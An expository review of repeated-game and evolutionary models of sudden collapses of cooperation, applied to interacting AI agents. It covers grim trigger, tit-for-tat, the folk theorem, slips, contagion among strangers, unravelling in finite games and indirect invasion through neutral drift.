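# Models of sudden collapse of cooperation among interacting AI agents

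## Repeated games and what counts as a collapse of cooperation

A collapse of cooperation is a fall from sustained high to sustained low cooperation that is fast compared with the period before it. It can happen among rival firms that have kept their prices high together, enemy soldiers who have tacitly agreed not to shoot to kill, or computer programs that share a resource. Most models of such collapses start from the repeated game, in which the same players meet round after round, so today's choice can affect how others act later. Economists, political scientists and biologists developed the theory for people, states and organisms, but it doesn't depend on what the players are made of. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that, as people hand them more decisions, autonomous AI agents face the same problem of cooperation. Some of these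 are LLM agents, which choose their actions by prompting a large language model.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

The central game in this literature is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. The usual payoffs come from Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

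| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S lead to the same result. The definition also requires 2R > T + S, so that players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. Here, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

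A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

Many papers use a simpler version, the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c alone measures how hard cooperation is.

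### Repetition, and the strategies it makes possible

Repetition changes the players' incentives to cooperate only if they don't know which round will be the last. If both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first round. The theory therefore gives each round a continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows, which acts as a discount factor. Axelrod, who writes it as w, says later payoffs count for less because players care less about distant payoffs and may never meet again. A payoff of 1 in every round is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9.

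A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that fixes what to do after every possible history. The set of such rules is enormous, and most of the work described here considers only a small subset. A memory-one strategy looks only at the previous round and consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first). Six of these strategies have names that recur in the literature. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2012) makes explicit that a full strategy also needs a first move, because the four probabilities do not determine it.

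| Strategy | First move | Probabilities after CC, CD, DC, DD |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Always-cooperate | C | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Grim trigger | C | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit-for-tat | C | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | (1, x, 1, x), with x above 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that made Axelrod's book famous, the second against more than sixty entries. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes overlooks a defection, with probability 0.1 in the version that *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) tests against language models. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (R or T) and changes it after a bad one.

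Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The memory-one rule (1, 0, 0, 0) behaves the same way as long as nobody makes mistakes, because a player who has defected once never sees the outcome CC again. But if both players later cooperate by accident in the same round, the memory-one rule goes back to cooperating, while classical grim trigger keeps defecting. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) points out this difference in usage for readers of the learning literature.

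### When the threat of punishment is enough

Suppose both players use grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ). A player who defects now earns T once and then P for ever, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, this threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns a discounted total of 30, while defecting earns 14. At δ = 0.5 both earn 6, and below that defecting earns more. No other punishment can lower the threshold for cooperation in every round, because a player who always defects never earns less than P per round.

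A threat to punish forever is credible only if the punisher would carry it out, even though doing so also hurts the punisher. Game theorists test this with subgame-perfect equilibrium. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) defines this as a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, that is, from every point that play could reach, including after a defection. Grim trigger passes this test because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

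More forgiving strategies need a higher continuation probability δ to sustain cooperation. Axelrod shows that tit-for-tat holds against every rival strategy only if δ is at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), which here means 2/3. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, a player does better against tit-for-tat by defecting every second round, collecting 5 and then 0. Against win-stay lose-shift, a single defection gains T − R at once and loses R − P one round later, when both players defect before they return to cooperation. The condition is therefore δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). With these payoffs the right-hand side equals 1, so no continuation probability below 1 is enough. (In the donation game the expression becomes c/(b − c), the condition that Geng and colleagues derive for learning agents.) The strategy that deters defection at the lowest δ is thus also the one that never forgives,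 which matters a good deal once agents make mistakes.

### The folk theorem and why it does not forecast

The threshold above applies to one way of cooperating, while the folk theorem is more general. Each player has a lowest payoff that the others can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is P, or 1. Under the folk theorem, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than this can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided that the players are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin prove this for subgame-perfect equilibrium in two-player games. In their construction, after a deviation, each player limits the other to this lowest payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the agreed path. A deviation during the punishment restarts it. With three or more players, they need an extra condition,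 roughly that each player can be rewarded separately for carrying out a punishment.

"Any feasible pair" includes mutual cooperation, at 3 each, and an arrangement in which one player always cooperates while the other defects every second round, for averages of 1.5 and 4. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and Axelrod proves that always-defect cannot be invaded by a lone newcomer, whatever the value of δ. At δ = 0.9, the same game therefore has one equilibrium worth 30 points to each player and another worth 10. Rasmusen (1992) summarizes the theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes.

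An existence proof shows that cooperation can sustain itself. It doesn't give the probability that a group will reach cooperation or explain how a cooperating group might stop, so it isn't enough to predict whether cooperation will last.

### What counts as a collapse

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) gives the most usable rule in the recent literature for recognising departures from cooperation. It simulates populations that swing between cooperation and defection, and measures their efficiency, which in the donation game equals the cooperation rate. A population enters the cooperative state when the rate rises above 0.9 and leaves it only when the rate falls below 0.7. It enters the defective state when the rate falls below 0.1 and leaves it when the rate rises above 0.3. The gaps between the entry and exit thresholds prevent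 small fluctuations from counting as changes of state. Nowak used the thresholds to measure how long each state lasts. They have no theoretical basis, but they allow a program to check whether cooperation stays high or low.

In his large populations under strong selection, the intermediate state is short-lived except at extremely high mutation rates. The population spends nearly all its time at one extreme or the other, as we would expect if cooperation falls abruptly.

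The abruptness of a fall in cooperation is better judged against the change that caused it than by speed alone, since fifty rounds may be slow for two programs and instantaneous for an evolving population. In the game above, a tiny drop in δ from 0.51 to 0.49 removes permanent mutual cooperation from the set of equilibria. The same kind of jump occurs in Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the dilemma, where defection in every round is the only equilibrium below δ = 1/2 and many others appear at exactly 1/2. If instead one more member of a population of a hundred turns to always-defect every month, cooperation may fall just as far, but "gradual decline" describes it better because it falls only as fast as members switch.

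Low cooperation is also not evidence of a collapse if cooperation never formed, as when two players defect from the first round. Backward induction from a known last round, taken literally, predicts this case because it rules out cooperation in every round, including the first.

### Four causes

Very similar records, a long stretch near full cooperation and then a drop, can come from quite different processes.

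In the simplest case, a slip sets off punishment while every strategy stays the same, and whether cooperation collapses depends almost entirely on what those strategies are. One mistaken defection between two grim-trigger players ends cooperation for good. Between two tit-for-tat players it starts an echo in which, as Akin notes, the pair alternates forever between CD and DC. This halves the cooperation rate and cuts the average payoff from 3 to 2.5. Two generous players who forgive a defection with probability x = 0.1 escape the echo after ten rounds on average. Two win-stay lose-shift players defect together once and then resume cooperating.

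Cooperation can also collapse when one or more agents switch strategy, even though the game has not changed. Someone may replace one program with another, or a learning agent may switch on its own. A learning agent updates on a finite sample of play, and an unlucky sample can move it from one equilibrium to another. Geng and colleagues analyze this in a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria even in a single round. Jumps occur in both directions, and their rate falls exponentially as the number of interactions used for each update grows.

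Drift is harder to detect because the cooperation rate may barely move while the population loses what biologists call robustness, its resistance to new strategies. In a population where everyone cooperates, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both earn 3 a round, so selection favors neither and their shares change by chance. If unconditional cooperators become common enough, a defector can spread by earning 5 a round from each of them. Nowak reports that his populations typically lose cooperation this way, when reciprocators become too lenient.

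Finally, cooperation can collapse when payoffs or conditions cross a threshold. In Axelrod's examples, δ falls. Pompey's allies deserted him, according to Caesar, once they thought his prospects hopeless, and customers of a manufacturer near bankruptcy begin to find reasons not to pay. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, instead let payoffs change. The benefit B and cost C of cooperating evolve along with the strategies, and a larger benefit brings a larger cost. Populations start at B = 3 and C = 1 and follow the line B = 1.25C + 1.75. By the time C reaches 10, the payoff from mutual cooperation has risen from 2 to 4.25, but the ratio of benefit to cost has dropped from 3 to about 1.4. Defection takes over while the payoff from mutual cooperation is still growing. This result depends on the trade-off between B and C, since cooperation survives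 when B can rise with C held fixed.

These causes can overlap, since a fall in δ gives agents a reason to switch strategies and drift ends with defectors invading. They should still be separated because they require different tests. If two grim-trigger players are returned to mutual cooperation after a slip, with their memories cleared, they will cooperate until the next slip. Cooperation fails in the first round after the same reset if one of them has switched to always-defect.

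### Models that derive cooperation from individuals

Equilibrium analysis handles thresholds well. It handles switching and drift less well, because it shows only whether any agent would gain by deviating, not how agents came to their strategies or how long they will keep them. The alternative is an emergent-property model, which specifies individual agents and their interactions and derives the group's level of cooperation from them. Axelrod describes the general approach as making assumptions about individual motives and deducing the behaviour of the entire system.

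Stewart and Plotkin's simulation is a clear example of cooperation collapsing because players copy one another, even though no player reasons about the future and no rule in the program specifies a collapse. The simulation has 100 players, each with a memory-one strategy and a set of payoffs. At each step the program draws two players, X and Y, and Y copies X with probability 1/(1 + exp[σ(s_Y − s_X)]), where s_X and s_Y are their payoffs against the whole population and σ is the strength of selection. Random mutations supply new strategies and new payoffs.

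Unlike the folk theorem, a model of this kind can predict how long cooperation lasts and how often it fails, but its predictions depend on the details. Nowak runs the same prisoner's dilemmas with the same memory-one strategies under different settings. With 100 players and a mutation rate of one in ten thousand, many of the games stay at low payoffs. With 1,000 players and a rate of one in a hundred, all of them reach the maximum payoff, although the folk theorem is equally true in both cases.

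The update rule can matter as much as the settings. Geng and colleagues find that, for learning agents in the repeated donation game, memory-one grim trigger becomes unstable when agents are very patient and rarely explore, even though it satisfies an equilibrium condition, a discount factor above c/b. A collapse in one simulation is therefore weak evidence until someone has varied the assumptions. Stewart and Plotkin varied some of their assumptions and found that cooperation still collapses under weak selection, when new strategies resemble old ones, and when payoffs mutate more rarely than strategies.

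## Equilibrium theory: why a slip, a known end or a doubt can end cooperation

Simulated populations often lose cooperation because new strategies invade. Cooperation can also fail when players keep the same strategies throughout, or switch for reasons they could work out by hand. Equilibrium analysis covers four such cases: a player doubts the partner, someone makes a mistake, a defection spreads among strangers, or everyone knows which round is last.

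### Doubt about the partner

The threshold δ ≥ 0.5 for grim trigger holds between players who are certain of each other. Suppose instead that a player thinks the other plays grim trigger with probability p and always-defect otherwise, and must choose between the same two strategies. On a per-round scale (total payoffs times 1 − δ), the choices earn:

- grim trigger: pR + (1 − p)[(1 − δ)S + δP]
- always-defect: p[(1 − δ)T + δP] + (1 − p)P

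Grim trigger earns more when p exceeds

p* = (1 − δ)(P − S) / [R − (1 − δ)T − δP + (1 − δ)(P − S)].

The numerator is the loss from cooperating for one round with a defector. The rest of the denominator, R − (1 − δ)T − δP, is the gain from cooperating with a grim-trigger player instead of exploiting it. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula reduces to (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| Continuation probability δ | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
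|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief needed to cooperate, p* | 6% | 20% | 50% | 69% | 100% |

At δ = 0.9, cooperating with a defector loses 1 point in total, while cooperating with a grim-trigger player gains 16. A player should therefore take the risk even if nine partners in ten are defectors. At δ = 0.6, the possible loss and gain are both 1 point. These numbers don't depend on how harsh grim trigger is. Tit-for-tat has the same p* because it also loses one round to always-defect and cooperates indefinitely with another tit-for-tat player.

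The formula applies in the middle of a match (one repeated game against one partner) as well as at the start. A grim-trigger player who has cooperated for a hundred rounds and now suspects that the partner has switched to always-defect faces the same choice as in round one, with p as the probability that the partner has not switched. At δ = 0.9, the player must be 94% sure of the switch before defecting first is the better choice. At δ = 0.6, a suspicion just above 50% is enough. A player who merely expects the partner to be suspicious also has a reason to defect, so suspicion can reinforce itself.

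Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a criterion for when to expect cooperation that accounts for this strategic risk. Their critical discount factor, (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), is strictly higher than the standard one. With the payoffs used here it equals 0.6, where p* is one half. Above it, grim trigger is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy, a property called risk dominance. Unlike the standard threshold, this criterion depends on the sucker's payoff S. If S falls from 0 to −5, the criterion rises to 0.8 while the standard threshold stays at 0.5.

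The same p* divides two basins of attraction, each a set of starting points that lead to the same long-run state. Suppose a share p of a population plays grim trigger, the rest always defect, and members gradually switch to whichever strategy earns more. Above p* the population moves towards full cooperation, and below it towards full defection. At δ = 0.6, a population with 55% grim-trigger players is in the cooperative basin. If δ falls to 0.58, p* rises to 57% and the same population is now in the defection basin, although cooperation is still an equilibrium and nobody has yet changed strategy.

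Experiments support the stricter criterion. Blonski and colleagues report that it had strong predictive power in their own test, and Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation may prevail only under conditions more stringent than subgame perfection. (Researchers have since applied the criterion to learning algorithms too.)

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed the doubt about what the other player would do. They had 100 students and 149 online workers each play 24 matches against a computer program that they were told used grim trigger. The payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15, which again put the standard threshold for δ at 0.5. Among the students, first-round cooperation rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Using earlier experiments, Duffy and colleagues estimate that cooperation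 between human partners would have risen over the same range from 46% to only 56% when they were inexperienced, and from 16% to 63% after 25 matches. People respond more sharply to δ when they know what the other side will do, as the doubt account implies. However, the comparison is between different experiments, and playing a computer also removes any wish to be kind to the other player.

### Slips

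Mistakes can end cooperation even between players who trust each other completely. If two grim-trigger players each defect by accident with probability 1% per round, the chance that neither slips in a given round is 0.99², or 98.01%. Cooperation therefore has about a 2% chance of ending in each round and lasts about 50 rounds on average.

The breakdown comes at a random time, often far from the average. Half of all such pairs have broken down by round 35, while one in ten is still cooperating after 114 rounds. The risk stays at 2% per round, whether a pair has cooperated for five rounds or five hundred, so the length of past cooperation does not help predict how much longer it will last.

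These slips hardly affect the incentive to cooperate. With 1% errors, the grim-trigger threshold for δ rises only from 0.50 to about 0.51. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, but it is certain to break down if the match goes on long enough. At δ = 0.9, however, a match lasts ten rounds on average, and only about 17% of matches include a slip.

A slip does less damage under tit-for-tat than under grim trigger, but the pair never fully recovers. The first mistake starts an alternation between CD and DC. The next one, again about 50 rounds later on average, almost always turns the alternation into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, with equal chances. Over a long match, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, so each agent cooperates half the time and earns an average of 2.25 per round at any error rate above zero. Rarer mistakes only make each spell longer.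 Cooperation falls, stays low for a while and then returns, unlike the lasting collapse under grim trigger.

Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, describes a strategy between these two called "Semi-Grim". It cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and randomizes otherwise. Breitmoser shows that the threshold of Blonski and colleagues implies an equilibrium of this form, which is robust to imperfect monitoring, where players can't reliably observe each other's moves. Randomizing gives a pair some chance of recovering from a slip. If both players cooperate with probability one half after a one-sided defection, they eventually return to mutual cooperation half the time and get stuck in mutual defection the other half. With 1% errors, this chance of recovery roughly doubles the average duration of cooperation, to about 100 rounds.

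### Price wars without cheating

Cooperation can break down even when nobody slips, because players can't tell cheating from bad luck. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this for a cartel. Each firm sees its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a rival has secretly produced more than its share, or just that demand was weak. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then compete for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

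A prisoner's dilemma version shows why the players can't drop the punishment. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the players see only a shared signal, which is bad 5% of the time when both cooperate and 50% of the time when one defects. They cooperate until a bad signal comes, defect for N rounds, and start again. A secret defection gains 2 points immediately and raises the chance of punishment by 45 percentage points. With these payoffs, three rounds of punishment are slightly too few to deter defection, and four are enough. The players then repeatedly cooperate for an average of 20 rounds and defect for four.

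In this equilibrium, nobody cheats during the cooperative phase and everyone knows it, so the players know that any bad signal is due to chance. They still have to respond with punishment, because otherwise players would gain by cheating. Cooperation can therefore break down when no one has cheated.

This temporary breakdown also looks the same as a permanent one for the first four rounds. Before calling a breakdown a collapse, an observer needs a record that runs well past the length of the punishment, and may not know that length.

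### Contagion among strangers

In a large group whose members meet at random and can't recognise one another, a victim can't single out the defector to punish. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that punishment can still deter defection if it falls on everyone. Each player cooperates until meeting a defector and then defects against all later partners. The defection spreads until it reaches the player who started it, and a patient player who foresees this won't defect first.

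If x is the share of players who defect, a player is still cooperating in the next round only if that player cooperates now and meets another cooperator. The chance of this is (1 − x)², so

x′ = 1 − (1 − x)².

After n rounds, the share still cooperating is the initial cooperating share raised to the power 2ⁿ. If one agent in a thousand defects at the start, the defecting share grows as follows.

| Round | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
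|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share defecting | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 87% | 98% |

At first the number of defectors doubles each round, and after five rounds 97% of the group still cooperates. Most of the fall comes between rounds 8 and 11. Each player follows the same rule throughout, so the abruptness comes entirely from how the group mixes. Unlike a slip between two grim-trigger players, this collapse can be detected early, but only by counting the defectors in the first rounds. The equation describes averages in a large population. In a small group, chance matters more, for instance when two defectors happen to meet and infect nobody.

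The argument is weakest in assuming that players would carry out their part of the punishment. Someone who has just met the first defector knows that almost everyone else still cooperates. Defecting now earns more from the next partner, but it also spreads defection faster, so cooperation ends sooner. Kandori's solution requires the sucker's payoff to be low enough that cooperating in a deteriorating group isn't attractive. Ellison removed this requirement by letting players coordinate on a random public event. He also argued that such equilibria need not be as fragile as people had thought, because this coordination keeps cooperation nearly efficient when mistakes are rare.

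Mistakes are far more dangerous in a large group than between two players, unless the punishment can be stopped. If a thousand players each slip with probability 1%, we should expect ten slips in the first round, and those alone would lead 92% of the group to defect within eight rounds.

Strangers also seem unlikely to settle on cooperation in the first place. Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, had people repeatedly play both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma with anonymous, randomly matched partners. Efficient play in the stag hunt did not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, although an equilibrium could have sustained it there.

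### A known last round

Backward induction rules out cooperation whenever both players know which round is the last. An LLM agent knows this whenever its prompt states the number of rounds.

People do cooperate in such games, and Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that selfish players may have good reason to. Suppose each player thinks there is some chance that the other is a conditional cooperator, who cooperates until the partner defects. A selfish player who defects early loses all the later gains from such a partner, so it is better to imitate a conditional cooperator until the end is near. The number of rounds in which anyone defects then has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the length of the game. Doubt therefore makes cooperation possible in these games, although it undermines cooperation when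 the end is unknown.

This gives a long stretch of cooperation followed by a sudden drop at a predictable time. But Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it leaves open what happens when the same people play one such game after another. The players may learn that others defect in the last round, start defecting one round earlier, find that others do the same, and so on. Game theorists call this unravelling.

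### Does human cooperation unravel?

An early experiment suggested that players defect earlier as they gain experience. Selten and Stoecker (1986) had people play 25 matches of ten rounds, with a new partner each time. According to *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), only 17.8% of the play in the first five matches followed the pattern of joint cooperation until someone defected, then joint defection. In the last five, 95.6% did. The average round in which players intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in match 13 to 7.4 in match 25. Embrey and colleagues are cautious about these two averages because Selten and Stoecker inferred some intentions from written comments and from a group of players that changed from match to match.

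Andreoni and Miller (1993) found the opposite. Over 20 ten-round matches, the average first defection moved later, from round 1.5 to round 5.5. As the reputation model predicts, cooperation was highest among players who were told they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reconciled the two results by reanalysing five earlier experiments and running a new one. In the new experiment, 212 students played 20 or 30 matches of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "difficult" game the temptation payoff was 87 and the sucker's payoff 5, and in the "easy" game they were 63 and 22. For a match of H rounds, the belief needed to choose grim trigger over always-defect is

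p* = (P − S) / [(H − 1)(R − P) + (P − S) − (T − R)].

| Game and length | p* | Round-one cooperation, matches 1–15 | Round-one cooperation, matches 16–30 | All rounds, matches 1–15 | All rounds, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 34.6% | 33.2% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
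| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 60.1% | 55.2% |

The payoffs in the two middle rows were chosen to give the same p*. Round-one cooperation did not differ significantly between these two games, though the eight-round game should have produced more of it if people cooperate in long games because they can't reason back through many rounds. A longer game seems to increase cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from cooperating.

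The trends conflict because people learn two things at once. They learn to use threshold strategies, which cooperate until a chosen round or until someone defects, and then defect for the rest of the match. This reduces stray early defections and makes the average first defection later. People who already use these strategies also learn to set their thresholds earlier, because the best reply to a partner who first defects in round m is to defect in round m − 1. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play consistent with a threshold strategy rose from 57% in the first match to 89% in the last. Cooperation fell steeply within each match, but among pairs that got past round one, the most common round for it to break down moved only one round earlier every ten matches.

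It is hard to tell from a 90-minute session whether this process reaches round one, so Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each participant and simulated 1,000 matches. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation was still falling slowly at the end of the simulation, when it was above 80% in round one. In the other three treatments, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

Mao and colleagues ran a longer experiment, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty weekdays, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1. For about a week, first defections came progressively earlier in the match. After day 7, the distribution of first defections no longer changed significantly from day to day. The overall cooperation rate stayed above 84% throughout the experiment. They attribute this stability to 36 "resilient cooperators", nearly 40% of the players, who kept cooperating until their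 partner defected, even though they earned less than the others from the second day on.

Mao and colleagues simulated 100 agents to find out how many resilient cooperators a population needs to sustain cooperation. With none, cooperation unravelled to round one within 400 matches. When resilient cooperators made up 40% of the population, cooperation held steady for at least 4,000 matches. The outcome switched at a share of about 10%.

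A short calculation with their payoffs gives the same 10%. Suppose all the selfish players defect from round one, and one of them considers cooperating until the last round instead. This loses 2 points against another selfish player but gains 18 against a resilient cooperator, from nine rounds at 5 points instead of 3. If resilient cooperators make up a share α of the population, the change raises the player's expected score when 18α exceeds 2(1 − α), or α is above 0.1. This is the same threshold as before, applied to a share of the population instead of a belief. By similar arithmetic, if α is 0.4 and the other selfish players defect from round 8, a selfish player scores more on average by waiting until round 10 than by joining them. Unravelling should therefore stop near round 8, and Mao and colleagues observed an average first defection in round 8.2 after day 7.

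The four weeks of data are good evidence for a long plateau. The claims that it is permanent and that 10% is a critical mass rest on the simulation, and the experiment did not vary the share of resilient cooperators. The players also knew how long the experiment would last and could guess that they were meeting the same people every day, which may have encouraged them to cooperate. Embrey and colleagues found a weaker effect when they removed the most cooperative participants from their own simulations. These participants slowed unravelling only to a limited extent.

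Unlike all these games, the matches that Duffy and colleagues ran had no known last round, and each ended at random with a fixed probability. If it is right to start cooperating against grim trigger in such a match, it is right to keep cooperating until the match ends. Yet only 22% of the students and 31% of the online workers never switched from cooperation to defection within a match. Duffy and colleagues interpret many of these switches as "end-timing", an attempt to defect in what the player guesses is the final round. End-timing among students rose from 10% of matches in the first half of the session to 14% in the second, so it doesn't look like a beginner's mistake. Some of the switching was probably confusion, since about half of the participants also cooperated at least once after triggering permanent punishment, which can only lose points. Only three of the 249 people chose optimally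 in all 48 of their decisions. So when one human player suddenly defects against another after a period of cooperation, the cause may be a guess that the match is about to end rather than distrust or a slip, and the record of moves would look the same in each case.

### How players get into and out of an equilibrium

All these calculations take the players' strategies and beliefs as given. They show whether a player would gain by switching strategy, but not where the beliefs came from, how quickly they change or who switches first. In finite games, this leaves much unexplained. Always defecting is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium in all four treatments that Embrey and colleagues ran, yet round-one cooperation in the later matches ranged from 19.5% to 88.2%.

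Explaining the speed of unravelling required the learning model, in which people start with different beliefs, update them after each match and don't always pick the strategy with the highest expected payoff. In a further simulation, players from the easy eight-round game faced the difficult payoffs with the same initial beliefs and learning rules. Cooperation fell below 10% in less than fifty matches. The change in payoffs turned a slow decline into a rapid collapse, but it did so through learning, which the equilibrium calculation doesn't include.

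Evolutionary simulations of the finite game show a similar delay. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to its limited set of strategies, which allowed many cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium of pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations, defectors eventually exploit cooperation and drive it out, but partial cooperation can flourish for long periods first, and the population can seem to have settled down. A run stopped during such a period would appear to show stable cooperation, even though the game's only equilibrium outcome is defection.

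## Evolutionary models: how cooperative populations become open to defectors

Nachbar's simulated populations stopped cooperating in a game with a known last round, where defection is the only equilibrium outcome. Evolutionary models predict that cooperation can also break down, repeatedly, in games with no known end, even though it remains an equilibrium throughout. This can happen without any change in the game or any mistake by a player.

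### How strategies spread

In these models, as in Stewart and Plotkin's simulation, players copy others who earn more, and random mutations introduce new strategies. Stewart and Plotkin let one player at a time copy another. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace the whole population at once. Each member of the new generation is a copy of an old player, chosen with probability proportional to payoff.

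Chance also matters because the population is finite. If one of N players has a new strategy that earns exactly as much as everyone else's, that strategy still has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, because players may happen to copy it. Biologists call this neutral drift. Selection favours a newcomer if its chance of taking over is above 1/N. In an example from *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a single tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors takes over with probability 0.013, slightly above the neutral 0.01.

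### Why no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable

A strategy X is evolutionarily stable if every other strategy Y either earns less against X than X does, or earns the same against X but less against Y than X does. The second condition covers ties. If Y spreads by chance until its users start meeting each other, X must then earn more against Y than Y does.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no pure strategy (one that never randomizes) passes this test. Two players with the same pure strategy who make no mistakes always go through the same sequence of moves, so most possible histories never occur. Two tit-for-tat players, for example, never defect in round three. If Y differs from X only after one of these unreached histories, Y plays exactly like X against both X and Y, so all the payoffs are equal and neither condition holds.

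Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed that such ties allow two newcomers to jointly invade any pure strategy if the future matters enough. One newcomer ties with the existing strategy, and the other makes their payoffs differ. Take a population of tit-for-tat players, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9. The first newcomer plays tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. It earns a discounted total of 30 against tit-for-tat, just as tit-for-tat earns against itself. The second plays suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies. Tit-for-tat alternates retaliation with this player and earns about 24, while tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection and earns 27. A few suspicious players are therefore enough to make tit-for-two-tats spread. But tit-for-two-tats never punishes a player who defects every second round. That player earns about 41 against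 it, but only about 26 against tit-for-tat.

Boyd later showed that mistakes can make some strategies evolutionarily stable, because every history of play then eventually occurs and selection acts on every part of a strategy. For games without mistakes, Stewart and Plotkin use a weaker condition, robustness, which requires only that selection favour no newcomer. In a large population under strong selection, robustness is equivalent to Nash equilibrium. Tit-for-tat is robust when δ is high enough, but robustness still allows newcomers that do as well as the residents, and these can be enough to bring cooperation down.

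### Indirect invasion

García and van Veelen's main example is a population that drifts from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate, which allows defectors to invade. They call this an indirect invasion because always-defect can't invade tit-for-tat until a neutral strategy, here always-cooperate, has spread.

We can work out how much drift this takes. Let y be the share of players who always cooperate. On a per-round scale, a lone defector earns T from each of them and (1 − δ)T + δP from each tit-for-tat player, while everyone else earns R. The defector does better when y exceeds

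y* = 1 − (T − R) / [δ(T − P)].

The fraction (T − R)/(T − P) is the grim-trigger threshold for δ. It equals 0.5 with the standard payoffs, so y* = 1 − 0.5/δ. A defector can invade once 44% of players always cooperate at δ = 0.9, or once 17% do at δ = 0.6. Longer games make invasion harder, but y* never rises above 50%.

A single always-cooperate player in a population of 100 has a 1 in 45 chance of growing to 45 copies before dying out, if no other mutations interfere. Everyone cooperates in every round during this drift, so it can't be seen in a record of moves.

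Mistakes speed this up by giving always-cooperate an actual advantage over tit-for-tat. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* points out that this advantage arises because a mistake between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long series of retaliations, which doesn't happen between two unconditional cooperators.

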